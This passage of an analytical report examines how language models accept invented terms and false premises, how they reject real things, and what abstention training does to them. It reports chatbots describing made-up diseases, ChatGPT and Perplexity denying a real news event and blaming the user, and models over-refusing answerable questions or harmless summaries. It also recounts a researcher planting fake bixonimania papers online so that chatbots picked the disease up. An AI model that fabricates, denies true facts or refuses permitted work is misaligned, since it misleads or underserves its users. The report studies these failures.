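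These figures exaggerate what happens with a single request, because a premise counted as uncorrected if the model fully accepted it in any version. A separate experiment compared the bare premise with one full set of task instructions. With the instructions, GPT-5.1 stated 30.0% of the false premises as fact, compared with 0.7% for the bare premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated 4.0%, compared with none. The increase for GPT-5.1 was still large, but much smaller than in the first comparison.

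The details about the user made almost no difference. Across six models, asking the model to leave out extra comment raised the rate of full acceptance by 10.1 percentage points, and setting a length limit raised it by 8.9. The limit doesn't seem to work by leaving too little room for a correction, since Gemini 3 Flash accepted 29.3% of the premises with a limit of 50 words, 39.5% with a limit of 3,000, and 14.7% with no limit.

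Chen and colleagues also measured how unexpected the words of a false premise were to Qwen3.5-9B, and found about the same level inside a task as outside it, with a correlation of 0.96. They conclude that the model still detects the error and that the task changes how it responds. This would fit the earlier evidence that a familiarity signal affects a reply only if something connects it to a refusal. On 134 premises that the model had corrected when they were presented alone but not inside a task, telling it to check facts raised the correction rate only from zero to 20.5%.

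### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not do consistently better on PhantomBench. In questions about meaning, the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters falsely accepted 22.8% of technical terms. The rate fell to 8.0% at 14 billion parameters, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama 3 accepted 26.4% with 8 billion parameters and 50.9% with 70 billion. Perhaps a larger model has learned more about the parts of a name and can use this to build a description, but nobody has tested this.

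Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had an especially large gap between types of question. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 4.1% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 72.7% when asked where they came from. On the medium setting, the 72.7% fell to 43.9%. This improvement is uncertain because the model finished only about a quarter of those answers before reaching its length limit, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones. They also compared reasoning models with different models rather than with non-reasoning versions of the same models.

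Specialist training reduced acceptance of invented terms in one model but increased it in two others. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, accepted 47.2% of invented medical terms, while the general model it came from accepted 90.1%. BioMistral, also a medical model, accepted 76.0%, while its general counterpart accepted 66.8%. SaulLM, a legal model, accepted 89.7% of invented legal terms, while its general counterpart accepted 63.8%. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a specialist model is better at recognising made-up terms in its field.

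All the models in PhantomBench date from 2025 or earlier. The nearest evidence for newer models comes from BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's test, as described by Arena, a company that compares AI models. Its 100 questions combine real terms in ways that make no sense, so it tests false premises instead of invented names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Some developers have made a lot of progress. For example, the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 rejected only 43%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every developer's models accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025.

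Arena also compared the same models with and without extended reasoning, and reasoning made detection worse in several model families. This comparison is better evidence about reasoning than PhantomBench offers. But BullshitBench has no sensible questions for comparison, so a model that objected to any oddly worded question would also do well on it.

### How realistic the names are

The way a tester makes up names also affects the results. *HalluLens* (2025) mixed parts of real names to make up species and medicines, and used language models to make up businesses, events and products. All 13 models tested accepted the mixed names more often. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the model-generated ones. The two methods covered different subjects, so the mixing may not explain the whole difference.

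Parts of real names carry real associations. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on profiles of made-up people, controlling how strongly a surname predicted facts such as city of birth. They then trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people outside the profiles. The stronger the link between surnames and facts, the less often the models gave that reply. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models a tenth that size. Familiar parts of a name can evidently give a model enough to guess from, which makes its training to abstain less effective.

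In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names for bacteria, 50 in each of four groups that differed in how realistic the names were.

| Kind of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus, invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| Invented genus, real species word | Pseudobacterium coli |

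Fifty-seven models rated their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive, instead of describing it. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed the answer "NA", for no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge at most 0.5% of the time, and the worst about 65%. Counting "limited" as an error widens the range to 0.5–92%. It isn't clear that "limited" should count, because it was the most modest answer available in the version without "NA".

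The best results here look far better than those on PhantomBench, but the two tests measure different things. This test doesn't ask models questions that assume the microbe exists. PhantomBench suggests that a model that rates its knowledge as "NA" here might still describe the microbe if asked such a question. Some of the names also contain hints, such as "Phantasmus", which suggests a phantom even to a reader who knows no bacteriology.

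In a separate check, Münch and colleagues compared the models' ratings for thousands of real species with the number of Google results for each name. The models could choose only among the three levels of knowledge, with no "NA" option, so the check can't show how often they would treat an obscure species as unknown. It can show whether they claim to know more about well-documented species.

### Why a score on invented names alone means little

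PhantomBench includes real names for comparison. Jung and Gonen measured abstention in 64 settings, which combined eight models, four types of question and two sets of names. Abstention on invented names correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare real names than with abstention on common ones.

They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to collect. The same result is a reason to distrust high scores on invented names, because a model that abstains on nearly all of them probably also abstains on many rare real things. The models that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common real names, so some of their success came from a general reluctance to answer.

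Two imaginary models show why this matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names rejected | 90% | 90% |
| Rare real names rejected | 20% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 0.2 |

A test with only invented names would rank these models as equal, although Model B hardly distinguishes rare real names from invented ones. The correlation doesn't show which of the two a real model resembles, because it would be just as high if every model abstained on rare names exactly 30 percentage points less often than on invented ones.

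*HalluLens* gives both kinds of error for the same models. The real questions had answers in Wikipedia, which the models had probably all read.

| Model | Invented names accepted | Real questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |

Of PhantomBench's six main models, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the fewest invented names, but it also refused 83% of the questions about real ones. GPT-4o accepted three times as many invented names but refused hardly any questions about real ones. Claude 3 Sonnet did worse than Qwen 2.5 14B on both measures, so the models differ in more than how readily they refuse.

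Calculating d′ from this table would be a mistake because the two sets of questions are too different. The invented names appeared in open requests for information, while the questions about real things were narrow, such as who played the flute on a particular song. A model could recognise the song but fail to name the flautist. *HalluLens* also found that Gemma models declined to give information about any medicine, real or not, which earned them credit on the invented ones.

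Liu and colleagues had already used control questions in 2023. Across their whole benchmark, GPT-4 did best, refusing 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. A version of Llama 2 without chat training refused 7.1% and 6.7%, so whether a question had an answer barely affected its refusals. But the real concepts included everyday animals, foods and countries, so the test gives little evidence about rare things.

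PhantomBench's scoring also counts non-recognition and denial together as abstention, so even its rare controls don't show how often the models denied real things.

### Are the invented names really invented?

Every rate of false acceptance depends on the tester being right that the names refer to nothing. "Levamisole dermatitis", an example from PhantomBench, shows how a tester can be wrong about this.

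Levamisole is a drug for parasitic worms that doctors once also used to treat rheumatoid arthritis. *Levamisole-Adulterated Cocaine* calls it the most common substance that dealers mix into cocaine. Dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, and there is good evidence that levamisole can cause it. *Levamisole Causing a Fixed Drug Eruption* (1994) cites skin rashes in up to 15% of arthritis patients who took the drug. Gupta and Gupta (2005), in *Drug rash due to levamisole*, describe a 33-year-old man who developed fever and itchy, red palms and soles after taking it. With his consent, they gave him the drug again under supervision, and the symptoms returned after five hours. ALiEM's *ACMT Visual Pearls Drug Induced Rash*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, lists dermatitis among levamisole's effects on the skin.

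The established diagnosis is levamisole-induced vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. *Levamisole-Induced Vasculitis* describes it as one of three syndromes linked to the drug. "Levamisole dermatitis" sensibly describes something that happens to patients, though it is not a standard name.

The search of Dolma missed this because it looked for the exact phrase, so a text about "dermatitis due to levamisole" would not match. The same method would label Bangstad syndrome as non-existent if the collection contained only GARD's long name for it.

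Because of the wrong label, PhantomBench would count it as a false acceptance if a model correctly defined levamisole dermatitis as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. It would also give a model credit for replying "There is no such condition", which might mislead a patient who had the rash. The best reply would explain that the phrase isn't a usual diagnosis and then describe the skin reactions that levamisole causes.

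Nobody has measured how many of the invented names happen to describe something real. One list of medical terms supplied 28,347 of the 62,411 names, about 45%. Many real medical terms consist of a cause or body part followed by a condition, so recombining them at random will sometimes produce a real one. Other combinations are much less likely to be real, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", which joins a word about urine flow to the narrowing of a neck artery. The published averages give each of the 17 lists equal weight, which limits the influence of the medical terms. Wrong labels also can't explain most of the difference between 7% and 73%, because the models were tested on the same names.

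Web searches have similar limits. *HalluLens* used one to check names such as "Storyhouse", supposedly a bookshop in Hong Kong, but a small shop may have no page that the search can find.

Invented names for product versions are especially likely to become real. One premise that Chen and colleagues used is that Gemini 4.5 has advantages over GPT-6.5. Google and OpenAI usually give new models higher numbers, so both models could appear and make the premise true. Another premise, that OpenAI and Anthropic merged in 2024, will stay false because the date has passed. Qwen3.5-9B corrected fictional versions less often than any other kind of false premise. When they appeared inside tasks, it accepted 26 of 38, compared with 24 of 85 claims that credited somebody with the wrong achievement. Training the model to reject every unfamiliar version number would improve that score, but the model would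 then also reject real versions it hadn't seen.

Labels for bacteria are more reliable. Münch and colleagues explain that a species name becomes official only after publication in a particular journal, and public registries list the official names. The registries are therefore close to a complete list, though each new issue of the journal can add names.

### What a sound test needs

Most importantly, a test needs rare real names that match the invented ones in form. PhantomBench comes closest because its rare names come from the same kinds of list as its invented ones, but it doesn't pair them individually. A tester could start with the rare real names, since those are harder to find, and invent a matching name for each. The match for Bangstad syndrome might be another Norwegian surname followed by "syndrome", once a specialist has checked that no such syndrome exists.

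The questions should also differ only in the name, as they do in the pairs that Itai and colleagues used. But a novel that hardly anybody has read would be a better control than *Pride and Prejudice*, which they chose.

To check whether spelling alone distinguishes the invented names from the real ones, the tester can run a program that uses only the letters, as Brzezinka did with the Polish names. If the program separates the two groups much better than chance, a model could do well on the test without having learned anything about the things named.

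Each pair should appear in a question about whether the thing exists, in one that assumes it does, and in an ordinary task, because error rates differ so much between the three. Scorers should count descriptions, non-recognition and denials separately. A specialist should also read the replies in which a model accepts an invented name, since some may be correct. This would take less work than investigating every name in advance, and would probably have shown that levamisole dermatitis is real, because a dermatologist could recognise it from a correct description. The specialist should read a sample of the denials as well, to find cases where a model wrongly denied that a condition exists.

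The tester should date each label and record where they searched. They should also avoid removing names just because a model gets them wrong. Nutter and colleagues dropped five of their 156 candidate names because Llama-3.3-70B misjudged whether they were real, and four of the five were made up. That was reasonable because they were measuring how further training changes a model's beliefs. In a test of how well models recognise invented names, it would remove some of the errors the tester is trying to count.

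Finally, the test needs enough real and invented names to measure both errors. If a model rejects 10 of 100 rare real names, its true rate of false rejection could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. A test with thousands of invented names and a few dozen real ones would measure false acceptance precisely but false rejection only roughly.

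## When models reject real things

Telling a model to look for false assumptions may stop it from describing invented diseases, but it can also make the model challenge true assumptions. When Wagner tried this on questions that people had really asked, the models began to challenge false assumptions, but they also challenged more than half of the true ones.

### Telling a model to look for false assumptions

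The questions came from CREPE, a collection taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE are labeled as resting on a false assumption. Wagner gave two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 120 questions with a false assumption and 120 without one. Each model got every question twice, once with a standard prompt for a short answer and once with a challenge prompt that added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

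Under the standard prompt, neither model openly challenged any premise. Under the challenge prompt, Llama challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, which gives the d′ of about 0.5 reported earlier. Qwen challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, a d′ of −0.07. With only 120 questions of each kind, that is indistinguishable from zero, so a user could not tell from Qwen's challenges whether a premise was false.

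Some of the false alarms contradicted well-known facts. One reply stated that Neosporin is not an antibiotic, although it is an antibiotic ointment that American pharmacies sell without a prescription. Another stated that drivers don't have to use headlights during the day, although some countries require it.

Even a justified challenge could misinform the user. When Llama explicitly challenged a false premise, its correction matched CREPE's reference correction only 53% of the time, according to an automatic comparison. Some of the other corrections were probably good but worded differently, while others replaced the user's mistake with a new one.

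### Letting a probe decide when to challenge

Wagner partly fixed the problem with a linear probe. He trained it on other CREPE questions, using the model's activity at the end of each question, before the model began its reply.

1. The model reads the question, and the probe scores how likely its premises are to be sound.
2. If the score is low, the system uses the challenge prompt. Wagner set the cut-off so that this happened for 35% of questions.
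3. If the score is higher, the system uses the standard prompt and the model just answers.

As a control, he also sent a random 35% of questions to the challenge prompt.

| Model | When it got the challenge prompt | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always | 74% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | At random | 26% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | When the probe's score was low | 42% | 14% | 0.88 |
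| Qwen2.5-7B | Always | 76% | 78% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | At random | 27% | 27% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | When the probe's score was low | 41% | 16% | 0.77 |

Random selection made both models challenge premises less often, but it didn't help them tell false premises from sound ones. The probe did help, so Qwen's internal activity evidently contained information about the premises that the instruction alone hadn't brought out.

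A better cut-off would probably not improve these results much. On a larger set of CREPE questions, the probes separated sound from false premises with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen. By the usual conversion, those areas correspond to d′ values of 0.87 and 0.78, almost exactly what the repaired systems achieved. The systems already use nearly everything the probes detect, so further progress needs better probes.

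With the probe, however, Llama misses 58% of the false premises, up from 26% with the challenge prompt alone. Half the premises in the test were false, whereas only a quarter of the forum's questions have a false premise. In 1,000 forum questions, Llama with the challenge prompt alone would make 185 justified challenges and about 428 unjustified ones. With the probe it would make 105 of each.

Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. Precision usually means the share of challenges that are justified, and that share rises less, from 56% to 75% on the balanced test and from 30% to 50% with the forum's own mix of questions.

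Using the probe to block questions altogether is worse still, because it turned away about three in four sound questions in a separate test. Wagner let the models answer only questions with a high enough score, and chose the cut-off so that at most 15% of false-premise questions would get an answer. Llama then answered 25% of the sound questions and Qwen 23%.

These experiments tested assumptions about mostly familiar things, not obscure names. A model has read a lot about antibiotics and almost nothing about Bangstad syndrome, so there is no reason to expect it to do better on the syndrome. The probe might do worse, because internal signals separate obscure real names from invented ones poorly, and Gemma-4-12B declined to describe obscure real athletes at least as often as invented ones. Both models in the experiment are also small, and with only 120 questions, Llama's repaired false-alarm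 rate of 14% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%.

### Tests that find few false challenges

Other recent tests seem to contradict Wagner's result, because the models in them hardly ever challenged a valid request.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models as shopping and entertainment advisers. Each model received a record of the user's past choices, a list of items to choose from and a request. For 400 requests, the researchers compared a valid version with one containing a single flaw. In one pair, the user wants Sunday brunch at a café listed as open from 7:00 to 14:30 that day. In the flawed version, the user assumes the café is closed on Sundays. The models wrongly criticised the valid request in only 24 of 4,400 replies (0.55%), and they noticed the flaw in 49% of the flawed versions.

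In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,080 photographs to 20 models and asked ten questions about each. The first three questions described something in the picture correctly, and the other seven repeated one mistake, such as calling a train a bus. The models wrongly corrected about 1% of the accurate descriptions and corrected about 37% of the inaccurate ones.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited Apple's small on-device model, which app developers can use. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, but declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%).

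The next table compares what the valid items asked of a model.

| Test | Valid items wrongly challenged or declined | Where a model could find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| RPCBench | 0.55% | In the prompt |
| FPCO-Dialog | About 1% | In the photograph |
| Apple model | 0.7% | In its memory |

RPCBench does include some obscure things, such as the book *Letters of Transit*, which appears in one pair of requests. But the prompt lists the book's length (144 pages) and publisher (The New Press), so a model can check the requests without having heard of the book. The researchers wrote every valid request so that the information in the prompt fully supported it.

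The photographs in FPCO-Dialog show people, vehicles, animals and food, including familiar subjects such as trains, which most models were trained on many pictures of. A harder version might pair a photograph of a saola, a rare relative of cattle from Vietnam and Laos, with a question that names it correctly. A model that had learned little about saolas might wrongly tell the user that the animal is an antelope.

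The Apple audit comes closest to the problem of unfamiliar names, because the model had to rely on memory. But Pandey and colleagues don't report how well known the subjects of the 150 questions were. If most were well known, the low refusal rate is unsurprising.

These results are therefore good evidence that models rarely dispute what they can see or already know, but they don't show how often models reject rare real things. Even if a test includes a few rare items, the average rejection rate could be low while models reject many of those items, just as models can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about rare things.

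The instruction to look for errors matters too. RPCBench and Wagner's experiment both tested Llama-3.1-8B. The 11 models in RPCBench made 24 false criticisms in total. Even if all of them came from Llama, it would have criticised only 6% of its 400 valid requests, compared with 57% of sound premises in Wagner's experiment. RPCBench gave the model the facts but didn't tell it to look for false assumptions, while Wagner's experiment did the reverse. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, but it shows that a model's rate of false challenges can vary with the test conditions.

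A low refusal rate on one task doesn't carry over to another. The Apple model that declined one answerable question in 150 also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18.4%), including emails and news stories. Three other small models refused none. Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference. These refusals aren't false rejections, because the model wasn't judging whether something exists, but they suggest that a model can be too cautious in one task and too trusting in another.

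### A true event that chatbots denied

News from after a model's training cutoff is neither in the prompt nor in its memory. On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning, the magazine Wired asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why this had happened. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's report.

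When a user asked about a real news event, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it then blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Marcus says Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

Perplexity also denied the event. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes its reply, which suggested that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The article calls the reply technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, since the reply also stated, without giving a date, that there had been no such invasion.

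The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff in September 2024, about 16 months before the raid, so it had no information about the event. But the cutoff doesn't explain why the model denied that the raid had happened. It could have truthfully replied, "I have no information about this, and my training text ends in September 2024."

The denial follows the same argument as the one about President Bangstad. If American soldiers had captured a foreign president in 2020, a model's training data would almost certainly have mentioned it, so the model's failure to recognise the event would be excellent evidence that it never happened. This argument is strong for important events before the training cutoff, but it fails for later events. A model that ignores the date will therefore be most confident in denying the news that most people are asking about.

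A web search would have given the right answer. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. They doubt that OpenAI had retrained the model in two days, and conclude that the system was inconsistent about when to search. They may be right, but far more had been written about the raid by January 5, and one attempt that day can't show how often the system would have searched on the first morning. A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted less computing power to it.

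CJR objects to Wired's description of the denials as "expected behavior", because these companies advertise live search as the way their products stay current. The objection is fair, but more searching would solve only part of the problem. Sometimes a chatbot can't search or finds nothing, and it then needs to say it doesn't know without claiming the user is wrong.

### How training to abstain can go too far

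Developers also train models to decline questions, which can cause overcorrection without any special prompt. A common method has four steps.

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. Where it answers correctly, keep the correct answer as the reply to learn.
3. Where it answers wrongly, make "I don't know" the reply to learn.
4. Train the model on both sets.

R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, was an early version of this idea. It divided training questions by whether the model already answered them correctly, then taught the model to add whether it was sure or unsure. *Alignment for Honesty*, published by Yang and colleagues the same year, proposed an over-conservativeness score to measure the side effect. The score is the share of previously answerable questions that the model declines after training.

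That score can look good while the model loses most of what it knew about rare things. Suppose a model could answer 600 test questions before the training.

| Subject | Right before training | Declined after training | Over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Rare | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 600 | 90 | 15% |

If the model also answered 400 questions wrong before the training and now declines 300 of them, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 84%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would call this a success, even though the model now declines most of the questions about rare diseases that it used to get right.

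This pattern likely comes from how the training examples differ. Most of the questions the model got wrong are about unfamiliar things, so declining whatever seems unfamiliar fits the examples well. But that rule also covers unfamiliar things about which the model has learned a correct fact or two. The labels are also noisy, because each depends on a single attempt. If a model answers a question correctly six times out of ten, there is a 40% chance that it gets the question wrong on that attempt and is trained to decline something it usually knows.

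The wording of the training replies determines whether a model learns to say it doesn't recognise a name or to deny that the thing exists. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand famous diseases with accurate descriptions, and a thousand invented ones with the reply "There is no such disease". The simplest rule that fits this data is to deny every disease that seems unfamiliar, so the model would deny that Bangstad syndrome exists. If the developer added obscure real diseases and used the reply "I don't recognise this name" for both these and the invented ones, nothing in the replies would teach the model to deny that a disease exists.

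Llama 3.1 8B may be an example of overcorrection. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse some questions, and this one refused most of the *HalluLens* questions about real things. *HalluLens* did not test the model without that training, so we can't tell how many refusals the training caused. Some were surely justified, since a small model doesn't store every detail in Wikipedia.

Some tests reward overcorrection. In one of Wagner's experiments, the items that the system was supposed to treat as unknown included the capitals of Nauru and the Comoros, two real countries chosen because a small model probably has little information about them. Any answer counted as an error, even a true one, so a system that correctly gave Moroni as the capital of the Comoros would have lost marks. This scoring is reasonable for checking whether a system detects the limits of its knowledge, but training a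 model to do well on the test would teach it to decline questions it can answer correctly.

### Answering more or declining more

The strongest current models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures. It tests models on 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics, which they must answer from memory. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining leaves the score unchanged. A model therefore gains by answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right.

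Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the answer.

In November 2025, leading models scored barely above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, whereas OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because their models knew more answers. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 40, but Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this mainly to higher accuracy. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, notes that the model ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know.

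The next version went further in that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 (57 on the usual scale) was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

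Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same trade-off in the version for general use. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from Fable 5's 65.4%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The table converts these figures into shares of all questions. It also includes results from a revised version of the test, taken from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of the start of November 2026. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the test.

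| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points. Half of the net increase in answers was therefore right, and at that rate answering and declining earn the same score. We would expect this if the model had mainly lowered its threshold for answering, although it may also have learned some new facts.

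Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, differs much more. It gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but far fewer wrong ones, and led the revised test with a net score of 54 against 46. By these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Gemini is better, so a pharmacist would probably prefer it, though somebody collecting ideas for a pub quiz might prefer Fable.

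A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model can get one by declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised test, at 4%, yet it was not among the top three for net score. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered at least about half. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

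It isn't clear how much of Gemini 4 Carbon's caution is overcorrection. A tester could find out by making it answer the questions it had declined. If it got more than half of them right, it would be losing points by declining. If it got only a tenth right, declining would be better for almost any user.

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the test can show how often a model declines to give a real fact but not how well it recognises an invented name. The test also has no separate grade for denials, so the published scores don't show how often a model wrongly denies that a real thing exists.

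## What each mistake costs in medicine and chemistry

In medicine, most of the evidence of harm concerns false acceptance. The best-known case began as a teaching aid.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was lecturing to medical and psychology students about where language models get their data. She told Scientific American that few of the students knew, and that many people who work in AI didn't either. So she invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it on the web to see whether chatbots would pick it up.

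### A disease with its own literature

In early 2024 her team published two posts about bixonimania on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints (papers put online before peer review) followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids that affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and software that detects it with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 6 May and reports a trial in which four weeks of blue light increased the pigmentation around people's eyes by 15%.

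The lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Neither he nor his university exists. The first paper includes the words "this entire paper is made up" and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second lists "fifty made-up individuals" as participants. Both acknowledge funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

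A specialist could have recognised the condition as invented without the papers' jokes. La Nación (2026) reports that Osmanovic Thunström chose a name ending in "mania" because that is a psychiatric term, which no eye condition would have. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The second paper sorts people into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the scale's six types are numbered I to VI.

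All the plain admissions are in the body of the two papers or in the notes at the end, so a person or search tool that read only the abstracts would have missed them.

### What the chatbots replied

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives several chatbot replies from April 2024, taken from a report in Nature. Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies answered questions that named the disease, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

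Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training text, but the April replies came too soon for that to be the cause. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, and she expected her pages to end up there. That takes months, and by the end of April the first preprint had been online for four days and the blog posts for a few weeks. Either the chatbots found the pages by searching the web, or they described an unfamiliar name as if it were real, as one did with Casper-Lew syndrome, about which nobody had planted any pages.

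One reply can be traced to the first preprint. According to La Nación, the AI search service Perplexity gave the prevalence as one in 90,000, a figure that appears in the preprint's abstract and is too specific to be a plausible guess. The source is harder to establish for replies that only repeat the name and mention blue light, especially if the question already mentioned blue light. Asking about a second invented disease with no planted pages would have shown how much the papers contributed, but Osmanovic Thunström describes no such comparison.

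She also tested whether a chatbot would produce the name without being given it. She described pink eyelids, and it suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out, said she spent a lot of time at a screen and mentioned glasses that filter blue light. The chatbot went through other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, and eventually reached bixonimania. This is stronger evidence than an answer to a question that includes the name, because the name could only have come from the planted text. But the chatbot produced it only after she had kept rejecting more likely answers and supplied the right hints.

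The possible harm is modest. The first preprint says that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. Somebody with an eye infection who followed that advice would delay treatment by two weeks. None of these accounts describes a patient who did so, and Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk low.

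Later replies were more cautious but still not correct. Copilot said that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both wordings suggest a real disease that doctors are slow to accept, which could encourage a worried user as much as the original replies did.

### How the disease reached a medical journal

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Patients with severe circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild circles averaged 3.1. In discussing why screens might matter, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and cites the second preprint, whose title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

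The false sentence did not affect the measurements, but it made a real finding look better explained than it was. It also gave bixonimania a mention in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. Nobody has tested that. For about 16 months, until Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026, a user who checked a chatbot's claim against the medical literature would have found apparent confirmation, even though one source had copied the other.

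Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It had been online for 23 months.

Human authors and editors can make this mistake without a chatbot. Retraction Watch's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal Medicine about a man with his heart in his abdomen. The authors had copied it from a roughly ten-year-old April Fools' joke. The report was retracted, as were five other papers by the same authors.

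### Invented details in clinical text

The 2025 experiment by Omar and colleagues, the source of Casper-Lew syndrome, measured how often chatbots accept invented medical details, which the single case of bixonimania can't show. Doctors wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models received every case in a shorter and a longer version. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of replies repeated or elaborated on the fabrication.

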